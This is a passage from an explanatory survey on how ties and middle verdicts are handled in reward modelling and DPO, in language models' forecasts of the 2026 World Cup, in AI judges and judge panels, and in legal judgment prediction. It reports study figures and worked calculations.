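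Other researchers train several reward models, one for each group of annotators. The system can then show several answers or select one that suits the user. This preserves the disagreement, but developers have to decide how to define the groups and when to use each model. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to individuals could reinforce the views they already hold.

### Training on other voting rules

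According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each pair's labels to the majority verdict before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule instead of Borda, and ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

A **maximal lottery** assigns each response a probability instead of a score. When annotators compare a response drawn from the lottery with one drawn from any other distribution, they prefer the first at least as often as the second. A Condorcet winner gets all of the probability. If preferences form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red by equal margins, each colour gets a probability of one third. Developers can approximate a maximal lottery by training a chatbot to win comparisons against versions of itself, a method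 called Nash learning from human feedback.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried one such method on the colour data. The model answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was among the options. When trained on cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas a model trained with standard RLHF gave only green. These tests used one prompt and three one-word answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show that the method would improve a full chatbot.

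Maximal lotteries also have an advantage when annotators' choices are noisy. Suppose that each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each annotator, who prefers the better of two with probability F(η × the difference in value). Halpern and colleagues report the worst-case ratio of the best response's average value to that of the response a rule selects. For large η, this ratio is at least about η for the Borda winner and may grow as fast as η². For a maximal lottery it is at most about η/2, which is the best any rule can guarantee from one comparison per annotator.

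The drawback is that between two responses, the lottery always chooses the one most annotators prefer, even if the split is 51% to 49%. It also provides no single score for ranking new responses, and near-copies of a response can affect it, although exact copies don't.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the single score and change the loss. For each comparison, their version of Copeland uses

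loss = −s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ²,

where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and s is an S-shaped curve that levels off for large margins. The second term stops the scores from growing without limit. An and colleagues prove that the loss gets the majority's direction right for any single pair. But the result for several pairs depends on λ. A large λ keeps the margins small, where s is almost a straight line, and the scores go back to the Borda order. If λ is small, the best scores do put a Condorcet winner first, but training may have trouble finding them, because a pair that the model gets badly wrong lies on the flat part of the curve and gives it little correction.

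An and colleagues also propose a loss based on the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. Like Copeland, Kemeny always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but adding a third response can change how it orders the other two.

| Method | 40/25/35 population | Colour example | Three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting first choices | Left | Blue | Tie |
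| Plain pairwise loss (Borda) | Centre | Red | Tie |
| Majority labels (Copeland) | Centre | Blue | Tie |
| Kemeny | Centre | Blue | Any of the three |
| Maximal lottery | Centre | Blue | One third each |

Every method based on pairs selects the compromise candidate when it is also the Condorcet winner. The methods give different results for red, which is broadly acceptable but loses to blue.

### Adding a verdict of "equally good"

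The plain pairwise loss has no tie outcome, so developers discard tied pairs or make annotators pick a winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) works out the effect of forcing a choice, assuming that preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model and that annotators choose at random when they see no difference. The random choices make every gap between two scores look smaller than it is. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77. Small gaps shrink by the largest proportion, which is 25% at θ = 3 and 44% at θ = 5. The sign of the gap never changes, so the better response still gets the higher score.

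Liu and colleagues corrected for this shrinkage in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They used a well-known set of human choices between assistant responses. A 160-million-parameter model picked the preferred response in 53.3% of test pairs without the correction and 60.4% with θ = 5. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of comparisons, excluding ties.

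Liu and colleagues had two AI models mark ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One found 847 and the other 3,553, too few to make much difference in ordinary training. Training with a tie outcome helped more as the researchers raised the proportion of tied pairs. But no people labelled any ties, and the same two models did both the labelling and the judging, so this is weak evidence about human preferences.

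Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO. They set the tie parameters so that two equally good responses tie half of the time (in the notation used earlier, θ = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 2 for Davidson). These values are above the thresholds of 2 and 1, so a tie is the top prediction whenever the two scores differ by less than 0.85 for Rao-Kupper or 1.39 for Davidson.

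For their translation tests, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. With the tied pairs added, the versions of DPO with a tie outcome translated about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original model, which helped to limit unwanted changes.

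The effect on recognising ties was much larger. The table shows results on new Chinese-English pairs, half of them tied, for models trained with the weakest penalty for moving away from the original model. In each row, the prediction is a win or a tie, whichever is more likely under the Rao-Kupper formula.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
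| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Recall for ties more than doubled between the first row and the last. More than half of the gain came from including tied pairs in the data, even when the loss had no tie outcome. With the strongest penalty tested, the Rao-Kupper version recognised only 43.5% of ties, so including a tie outcome doesn't guarantee high recall.

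Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs was also badly overconfident. For tied translations, the gap between the scores it gave the two averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 13 implies near-certainty that one translation is better, though the two were almost equal on the quality measure. With the Rao-Kupper version, the gap averaged 0.0, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

### Scoring equally valid answers alike

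A reward model without a tie outcome can still give two responses equal scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The mark depends partly on whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scored red at 5, green at 3 and brown, a wrong answer, at 2.5 would pass the first part but fail the second.

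The spread matters because later training magnifies it. If red scores 1 point more than green, ideal training with β = 5 multiplies the odds of red over green by e^5, or about 148. The chatbot would then almost never say green, although both answers are equally good.

The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list score from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100 on these prompts. The model with the best overall result, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2, behind several others. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one set of preferences, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. All three used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so a model can learn to treat valid answers alike even when its loss has no tie outcome.

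It is less clear how much these results matter for the finished chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. Scores on the tie prompts were less closely related to success on these tests than scores in most other categories were. They explain that none of the tests directly measures how well a model handles ties. A test of how varied a chatbot's correct answers are would be more informative.

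*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes the tie prompts among its evaluation categories, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves them out because its method requires one correct response and three wrong ones. Tie prompts are only 5% of the benchmark's prompts but count for a sixth of the overall result, so an average without them isn't comparable with the full one.

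## Language models forecasting the 2026 World Cup

Because of a formula or a fitted parameter, the statistical models in earlier sections seldom or never rank a draw first. A language model has no fixed formula for goals, so it can give a draw any probability or name it as the result. Several research groups had leading language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. The models picked far fewer draws than occurred, but the published figures give little reason to think they picked too few.

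### One pick per match

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fill in a prediction card for each match with the result, the exact score and five other bets. All six could search the web, and their prompts contained files on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap line, which shows which team is favourite and by how much. Only the first 90 minutes counted, so a knockout match that went to extra time counted as a draw.

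Each model picked between 8 and 14 draws, and 27 matches ended level. In the first section's 1,000 matches, a forecaster who knew the true chances would also pick too few draws, 100 when about 276 occur, a ratio of 36%. The models' ratios were similar or higher, between 30% and 52%, so the gap may not show the excessive caution about draws that Wang and colleagues see in it.

Their recall for draws must still have been low. If every draw they picked had been correct, recall would have been 30% to 52%. If each pick had about a one-third chance of being correct, the lowest probability at which a draw can be the most likely of the three outcomes, 3 to 5 picks would have been correct, for a recall of 10% to 17%.

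The models picked the bookmaker's favourite in 85.6% to 90.4% of matches. The other 10 to 15 picks per model were mostly draws, so the models rarely picked an outsider to win. On average they got 63.9% of results right, compared with 64.4% for always picking the favourite, a difference of half a match. When they didn't pick the favourite, they were therefore right about as often as the favourite won.

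The results by round show that some of the draw picks were correct.

| Round | Matches | Draws | Models' average accuracy | Always backing the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group stage | 72 | 20 | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Round of 32 | 16 | 3 | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| Round of 16 | 8 | 1 | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Quarter-finals | 4 | 2 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Last four matches | 4 | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

In the round of 32, the favourite won all 13 matches that weren't drawn, so a model that never picked a draw could get at most 13 right. The six models made 83 correct picks in total, and none made more than 14, so five of them must have made 14, including at least one correctly predicted draw each. Those five may tend to avoid draws, but no structural limit prevents them from predicting one.

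### Why 2-1 was the usual score

The models predicted 2-1 in 28.0% of their exact-score forecasts. This suggests that they picked a winner first and then the most likely score for that win, rather than the most likely score overall. For example, one team might have 1.6 expected goals and the other 1.3, which together match the tournament's average of 2.9. If the goal counts are independent and Poisson-distributed, the most likely score is 1-1, at 11.4%, while the stronger team's most likely winning score is 2-1, at 9.2%.

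The instructions encouraged this approach because every answer on the card had to be consistent with the predicted score. If a model's forecast had 1-1 as the most likely score but a win as the most likely result, the model could enter only one of them, and leaving out 1-1 meant one fewer predicted draw. The exact scores were right 13.5% of the time, no better than predicting the tournament's most common score for every match.

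### Probabilities instead of picks

*LLM-SoccerArena* asked for probabilities as well as a score. Seven models, including the three named above, forecast each of the 104 matches at three different times, with and without web search, and with two versions of the prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

To check calibration, the researchers averaged the seven models' forecasts from about 24 hours before kickoff. The mean forecast probability of a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn. The difference of −3.2 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.5 to +4.9, so it could easily be chance. The forecasts of home wins, draws and away wins showed no consistent bias. But 104 matches are a weak test, since a 3.2-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 700 matches.

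The two studies report different numbers of draws. A rate of 27.9% means 29 draws in 104 matches, two more than Wang and colleagues counted, although both studies use the score after 90 minutes. Neither study explains the difference. It may come from knockout matches that went to extra time, where it is easy to record the final score by mistake. With 27 draws, the observed rate would be 26.0% and the shortfall only 1.3 points.

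The studies also differ on how often picking the bookmakers' favourite was correct over the same 104 matches: 67 times in Wang and colleagues' study, 66 in *LLM-SoccerArena* and 71 in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026). They took their odds from different bookmakers and at different times, which may explain part of the difference. A gap of a few matches between models in different studies is therefore little evidence that one model forecasts better.

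*LLM-SoccerArena* does not report how often a draw had the highest probability in a forecast, or how often those forecasts were right. The researchers have released every forecast, so both figures could be calculated.

The number of predicted draws depended on the order of the questions in the prompt. One version asked for the most likely score first and then the probabilities, and the other reversed the order. Putting the probabilities first hardly changed accuracy. It raised the share of drawn scores by 4.0 percentage points, nearly all of them 1-1, but lowered the mean probability of a draw by 0.2 points. A rise in drawn scores therefore doesn't show that the models gave draws a higher probability.

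The models often predicted a score that didn't match the result they rated most likely. Without web search, this happened in 31.0% of forecasts when the prompt put the score first and 37.6% when it put the probabilities first. With search, the figures were 16.2% and 20.3%. Almost all of the increase came from forecasts that gave a drawn score but rated a win most likely. If most of the other mismatches were of the same kind, the models gave drawn scores in about a third of forecasts without search and at least a sixth with it. In Wang and colleagues' study, where the score and the most likely result had to agree, draws were only 8% to 13% of picks.

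### Twelve Chinese systems

*12个国产AI猜了100场球* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a public contest between people and twelve Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Over the first 100 matches, the systems picked the right result 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for human users. All twelve were wrong in 15 matches, 11 of which were draws.

Always backing the favourite gives the same share of draws as the 11 out of 15 (73%), so that share need not reflect a particular weakness at predicting draws. In Wang and colleagues' data, that strategy was wrong in 37 matches, 27 of which (73%) were draws. A forecaster who never picks a draw gets every draw wrong, but gets a decisive match wrong only if the outsider wins.

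The contest also has evidence that the systems could pick draws. Of the 20 draws in the group stage, at most 11 were missed by every system, so at least nine were correctly picked by at least one. The knockout rounds are harder to use because the contest doesn't seem to have scored them on the 90-minute result. Nine systems got all four quarter-finals right, although two of those matches were level after 90 minutes.

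Some of the draws that all twelve missed, such as Spain against Cape Verde, would have been poor top predictions. 刘 points out that teams can draw without being equally strong, since a weaker team can defend deeply and a stronger one can waste its chances. In such a match, a forecaster may be right to make a win for the favourite the top prediction, even if the result is a draw.

### Odds, scarcity and the single pick

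The models may have avoided draws because they copied betting odds. Ding and colleagues compared four models' forecasts with the odds and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 for the probability that the first-named team would win. The models' mean draw probabilities, between 22.7% and 23.8%, were also close to the market's 22.9%.

The forecasts' closeness to the betting market is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because team strength explains most of the variation between matches and any two competent forecasters will therefore agree closely on who is likely to win. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts and Claude in all of them, yet both stayed close to the market. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the seven models' forecasts were about as similar to one another without web search as with it, so models that could not look up the odds had still learned much the same things about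 the teams.

Copying would also leave the main question open, because a model that copies the odds ranks a draw first exactly when the market does. The market's draw prices, as seen earlier, are well calibrated.

The draw was probably the most likely result in only a few matches. If two equal teams' goals follow independent Poisson distributions, a draw is the most likely result only when the expected total is below 1.76 goals, and the tournament averaged 2.9. World Cups also include many mismatches, in which a draw is even less likely to be the most probable result. The betting market did make the draw favourite in at least two matches, Paraguay v Australia and Algeria v Austria, where a draw suited both teams. If there were only a few more such matches, each model's 8 to 14 draw picks were more than the odds alone would justify.

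In Ding and colleagues' study, each model could also place a virtual bet of up to $100 per match on any result. A bet on a draw can make sense even when a win is more likely, if the odds are generous enough. Claude bet on draws and outsiders more often than the other models. 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and these lost 24% of the money staked. This loss does not suggest that Claude had found draws that the market underrated, but Claude placed only 73 bets in all, and the figure combines draws with outsiders.

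The shortage of draws looks so severe because the models had to pick a single result, and a draw with a 25% chance is never the most likely of the three possible results. Wang and colleagues collected only picks, so their data cannot show whether the models gave draws too little probability. In the two studies that collected probabilities, the average probability given to a draw was a few percentage points below the observed rate, a gap that could be due to chance.

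The scarcity of draws and the practice of picking one outcome per match could by themselves explain the results, but the models' draw probabilities may also lack resolution. None of the studies reports how well those probabilities separated draws from other matches.

### Why combining the models adds little

Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters make different mistakes. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the average correlation between two models' probabilities for the same matches was 0.943, so the models differed too little for combining them to help much.

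We can calculate the benefit of averaging exactly when the measure is squared error. Let p_i be model i's probability for an outcome, p̄ the average over the models, and y either 1 or 0 depending on whether the outcome happened. Then

average of (p_i − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (p_i − p̄)².

The left side is the error of a typical model, and the first term on the right is the error of the averaged forecast. The last term is the disagreement among the models, which is exactly how much lower the averaged forecast's error is. Summed over the three outcomes, the disagreement was only 0.0047, compared with an error of about 0.52. The models typically differed from their average by about 4 percentage points per outcome. If all of them put a draw near 25% and a win near 40%, differences of that size do not make the draw the most likely outcome.

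A majority vote uses even less information, because it ignores differences that don't change a model's top prediction. Ding and colleagues' four models made the same pick in 96 of the 104 matches and split three to one in the other eight. ChatGPT and Grok agreed on every match, so both were always in the majority. A vote among the four would therefore have produced the same picks as ChatGPT and the same 68.3% accuracy.

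Wang and colleagues' six models disagreed more often, but their majority vote was right in only 68 matches (65.4%), one more than always backing the favourite and one fewer than Claude alone. As with the earlier ensembles, a draw that every model ranks second gets no votes.

Models can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Before the tournament, the seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* predicted the winner of each group, with and without web search and with both versions of the prompt. All 28 sets of predictions had Portugal winning Group K, but Colombia won it.

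## AI judges: ties, middle scores and panels

Developers also use language models to grade other language models' answers. An AI judge scores responses or chooses between them, and its verdicts determine leaderboard positions and which of several draft answers a user gets. How often it declares a tie depends on the question it is given, how a program reads its probabilities, and what happens to ties afterwards.

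### Three formats

In the simplest format, the judge has to pick the better of two responses, A or B, even if it rates them equal. Another format adds "tie" as a third option, and some versions have five options to separate clear preferences from slight ones. In the third format, the judge scores each response separately, for example from 1 to 9, and a program compares the scores. The judge isn't asked about ties, which occur when the two scores are equal. Only this format can record a middling opinion of a single response, such as 5 out of 9.

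Before a language model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible verdict. A judge might give 40% to A, 25% to a tie and 35% to B. The usual method takes the most likely verdict, or mode, which is A. It also returns A for a judge that gives A 98%. If A counts as 1, a tie as 1/2 and B as 0, the first judge's mean is 0.40 + 0.25/2 = 0.525, close to the 0.5 of an exact tie, while the second judge's is at least 0.98.

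The mean of 0.525 is above one half, so someone who needs a winner would still pick A, but they would know how narrow the lead is. Rounding the mean to the nearest verdict gives a tie. It would also give a tie for a judge that is split 50-50 between A and B and assigns no probability to a tie, which is a rather different opinion.

Taking the mode of a judge's probabilities suppresses ties when a tie is one of the options, but creates them when the judge scores each response separately. Suppose a judge gives response A a 30% chance of an 8, 60% of a 7 and 10% of a 6, and gives response B 10%, 60% and 30% for the same scores. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, although their means are 7.2 and 6.8.

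### Mean against mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two readings for GPT-4o and three small open models. They used pairs of responses with a known human preference: 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, where they kept only pairs on which all annotators agreed. Choosing the right response earned one point and a tie earned half a point. Across all formats and subsets, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows accuracy when the models scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning.

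| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Ties account for nearly all of the difference. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores (the modes) were equal for 17% of pairs, and the mean scores were higher for the right response in 72% of those pairs. An average credit of 0.72 instead of 0.5 on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points, out of a gap of 4.0. For Llama, the modes tied on 35% of pairs and the means were right on 69% of those, which adds 6.7 points out of 7.1.

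A tie was never the right answer for these pairs, so the accuracy figures can't show which reading works better for equally good responses. MT-Bench provides some evidence. Wang and colleagues also used all 1,814 of its pairs, including those that divided the annotators, and took the average human opinion as the target. The mean squared error was 0.145 for GPT-4o's mode and 0.097 for its mean, compared with 0.142 and 0.104 for Llama's.

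Moving from a 9-level scale to a 99-level scale slightly increased ties between GPT-4o's modal scores, to 20% of pairs. Ties between its mean scores, rounded to the nearest whole score, fell from 16% of pairs to 3%.

Asking the judge to explain itself first removed much of the mean's advantage. By the end of an explanation, the model has usually put nearly all of its probability on one verdict, so the mean and the mode are almost the same. When the judges scored responses separately on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the mode's by only 1.4. The small models, however, needed an explanation when they compared two responses directly. All four judges are old, and many current models reason at length before answering, so their final probabilities may well be too concentrated to be of much use. Another option is to ask the judge outright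 how likely A is to be better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried this with GPT-5 and found an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities of the verdict tokens.

### Why tie rates differ so much

Landesberg's main experiment had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. Two answers to the same prompt got equal scores 66.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, but this isn't enough to explain the ties, because independent scores spread evenly over 20 values would match only 5% of the time. For two thirds of pairs to match, the answers to any one prompt must nearly always have shared one or two scores. This was probably partly because three of the four answers to each prompt came from the same model.

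The same judge almost always picked a winner when it compared answers directly. On a set of 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while a prompt that offered A, B or a tie produced ties only 3.9% of the time. On the 3,662 pairs with equal scores but a preference in the reference data, direct comparison picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

Direct comparison may give too few ties. A tie was most plausible for the roughly 520 pairs that had equal scores and were also tied in the reference data. Based on the published totals, GPT-5 can have called at most about 200 of these pairs ties when comparing them directly, so it named a winner in at least three fifths of them.

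Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, report tie rates of 24% to 45% for a format that has no tie option. Four small open models decided which of two passages better answered a search query, and they saw each pair in both orders. If a model's choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. (The 24% looks like a misprint. That model's correct choices, wrong choices and ties add up to only 94%, and they would add up to 100% if its tie rate were 29.8% instead of 23.8%. The true range is then 30% to 45%.)

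Human assessors had rated one passage in every pair as better, but nearly a third of the comparisons between a top-graded passage and an irrelevant one ended as ties. In about three quarters of the ties, the model chose a different passage when the order was reversed, giving more than 95% probability to its choice each time, so it would be wrong to read these ties as judgments that the passages were equally good.

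Instructions can also produce ties. AI judges tend to prefer answers with citations even when the citations add nothing. Between two answers with the same content, GPT-5.5 picked the one with citations 85.8% of the time. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested increasingly strict prompts that discourage this preference. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the supporting argument. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

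With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and the rest were ties. Under the strictest prompt, a stress test, the rates fell to 15% for DeepSeek, 11% for Claude and 2% for GPT-5.5. The judges were still right at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a check that used only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

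Some of the ties were appropriate. A tie is correct when two answers have the same content, and reasonable when people can hardly separate them, as in another set of 100 pairs where at least one annotator called a tie in 96. An overall tie rate counts these ties together with those that hide a visible difference. Zhao and colleagues largely avoided the harmful ties by splitting the judgment into two calls. The first removed the citations and recorded what each answer supported or omitted, and the second compared the records. All five judges they tested then chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time, but this method cost more than five times as much as a single call.

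| Format | Pairs | Judge | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, 0–100 | Chatbot answers | GPT-5 | 59.8% |
| A, B or tie | The same answers | GPT-5 | 3.9% |
| Separate scores, 1–9, mode | Chatbot answers with a known winner | GPT-4o | 17% |
| Separate scores, 1–9, mode | The same answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% |
| A or B, in both orders | Search passages | Four small models | 30–45% |
| A, B or tie, plain prompt | Complete and incomplete answers | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
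| A, B or tie, strictest prompt | The same answers | GPT-5.5 | about 98% |

Two comparisons in the table use the same judge and the same pairs and differ only in the question. The tie rate changes by 56 points in one and 98 in the other, so most of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from differences in the question. In the search tests, ties also became more common as the passages got closer in relevance. Weaker judges also seem to tie more, at least when a program compares their most likely scores.

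### Half credit and swapped orders

Two automatic leaderboards, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, count a tie as half a win, according to Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Elo uses the same rule, which makes ties shrink the gaps between models. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and half credit for ties, the complete answers would score about 51% under the strictest anti-citation prompt, down from 100%, although they almost never lost.

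How researchers treat ties when they evaluate AI judges can change which judge looks best. The table applies three conventions for ties to the search judgments for 2019 from Yu and colleagues.

| Judge | Ties count as wrong | Half credit | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6% | 73.6% | 84.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 72.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.6% | 73.3% | 92.7% |

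Llama is 7 points ahead of Qwen if ties count as errors and 8 points behind if ties are left out. If ties get half credit, the two score almost the same.

Half credit also affects whether a judge should ever call a tie. If every test pair has a winner, calling a tie earns 50%, the same as a coin toss. For the judge that gives A 40%, a tie 25% and B 35%, naming A would earn 40/75, or 53%, on average. If the test included real ties at the judge's predicted rate, and a verdict one step from the truth earned half a point, calling a tie would earn 62.5% and naming A only 52.5%.

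AI judges often favour a response because of its position, so developers commonly run each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. Suppose that, apart from position, a judge scores response A above response B by μ, and that being shown first adds b to a response's score. The judge picks A in both orders if μ is above b and B in both if μ is below −b. In between, its verdicts conflict and the result is a tie. This range corresponds to the middle category of an ordered model, but its half-width is the judge's position bias, so a more biased judge will report more ties for the same responses.

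The convention also ignores how strong each verdict was. If a judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the verdicts are A and B, and the result is a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 65%. Wang and colleagues tried both methods on RewardBench, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing between A, B and a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from the two runs and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. A tie already earns half credit, so resolving one correctly adds only the other half. The rise of 16.4 percentage points therefore suggests that at least about a third of the pairs had been ties.

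But squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because picking the wrong winner adds more error than calling a tie. Keeping the mean as a number avoided this trade-off, giving 73.2% accuracy and an error of at most 0.222.

**Repeated runs.** A judge can change its verdict when it is given the same question again. Ayyagari ran each comparison ten times with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time, compared with 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's changes were concentrated in about one comparison in eight, where two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time. Changes seem most likely in close calls. If a judge puts 40% on A, 25% on a tie and 35% on B, a shift of just over 2.5 points from A to B is enough to change its verdict to B, and a tie never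 ranks first along the way.

These changes mostly averaged out over a whole leaderboard. Gemini put the same models in the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. Two versions of Claude Sonnet were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

### What a panel's vote discards

Like the ensembles described earlier, a panel of AI judges that only counts votes doesn't recover ties. If five judges each give A a 40% probability, a tie 25% and B 35%, all five vote for A.

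Majority voting also doesn't account for how readily each judge calls a tie. Suppose two judges name a winner whenever they see any difference, and a third calls a tie unless the difference is large. Votes of A, A and tie suggest a slight lead for A, and three votes for A suggest a big one, but the majority verdict is A in both cases. Averaging raw scores has a similar weakness, since a lenient judge's 4 out of 5 may mean no more than a strict judge's 3.

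Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, gives each judge its own thresholds. If θ is the quality of a response, the chance that a judge's rating is k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = F(αθ − β_k),

where F is the logistic curve of the ordered logit, the β_k are the judge's thresholds, and α is its reliability, meaning how strongly its ratings respond to quality. A computer estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without human labels. A judge that rates almost at random gets an α near zero and so has little influence.

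The ln 2 condition for ordered models applies to each judge separately. With three verdicts, a tie can be a judge's most likely verdict only if its two thresholds are more than 2 ln 2, or 1.39, apart. But a panel's combined votes can still indicate that two responses are equal, even if none of its judges can rank a tie first. If four judges have the same thresholds and reliability, and two vote for A and two for B, the best estimate of the difference between the responses is zero.

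Ahn drew 100 panels of five judges from ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings of summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings when only 50 items were available.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 0.524 | 0.683 | 0.430 |
| Mean score | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Judge-specific thresholds | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.445 |
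| Thresholds and reliabilities | 0.540 | 0.723 | 0.450 |
| Full AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

The median, the closest of these to a majority vote, does clearly worse than the mean on dialogue, where some rating scales have only two or three points. Thresholds alone improve on the mean by at most 0.009 and slightly lower the result for dialogue. Reliabilities add more, between 0.005 and 0.013. The full version, which also uses the links between qualities such as coherence and relevance, helps a little more when there are several qualities to rate. Most of the modest benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to poor judges.

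Ahn also adapted the method to pairwise verdicts, with an optional threshold for ties. The verdicts came from the same ratings, and equal ratings counted as ties. On the 50-item summary sets, the correlation was 0.538, compared with 0.521 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. These correlations measure the overall ranking, not whether the panel identifies ties any better.

The method assumes that judges make independent errors once the true quality is known. Models from the same family may not, though AGORA still beat the mean in about 96% of the panels with two such models. A bias common to every judge is harder to handle, because comparing the judges with one another can't reveal it.

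If all the judges call too few ties, correcting them requires some human verdicts. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit an ordered logit with one set of thresholds for an AI judge and another for people. Their method converts the judge's probabilities into a position on a common scale, then uses a small set of human labels to find where people's thresholds lie on that scale. It can also allow for features that sway the judge more than people, such as length.

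The 40/25/35 judge corresponds to a lead of 0.107 for A and thresholds 0.51 either side of the centre. Suppose people call equally good responses a tie 40% of the time. Their thresholds are then 0.85 either side of the centre, and with the same lead, the predicted human verdict is 32% for A, 40% for a tie and 28% for B. A tie is now the most likely verdict, although the judge would have chosen A. In tests with six AI judges and two collections of human ratings, the corrected predictions matched people's verdicts more often than the raw ones and were better calibrated.

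### Claims that partly succeed in court

Judges can also reach a middle verdict by granting part of what a claimant asks for. Some researchers who build models to predict rulings don't give this outcome its own label. Two studies of Indian appeals, *Vichara* (2026) and *NyayaRAG* (2025), count a partly successful appeal as a success. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) sorts 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals into wins, losses and "other", which covers rulings such as an order to submit more evidence. A model trained on any of these labels can't predict partial success, however good its inputs are.

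Studies of Chinese civil cases usually keep the middle outcome. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) codes full support as 1, partial support as 0 and dismissal as −1. In the 432 cases in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the courts fully supported 35.5% of claims, partly supported 33.3% and dismissed 31.2%. Partial support is much more common than a draw in football, and a model with even a little relevant information should often rank it first.

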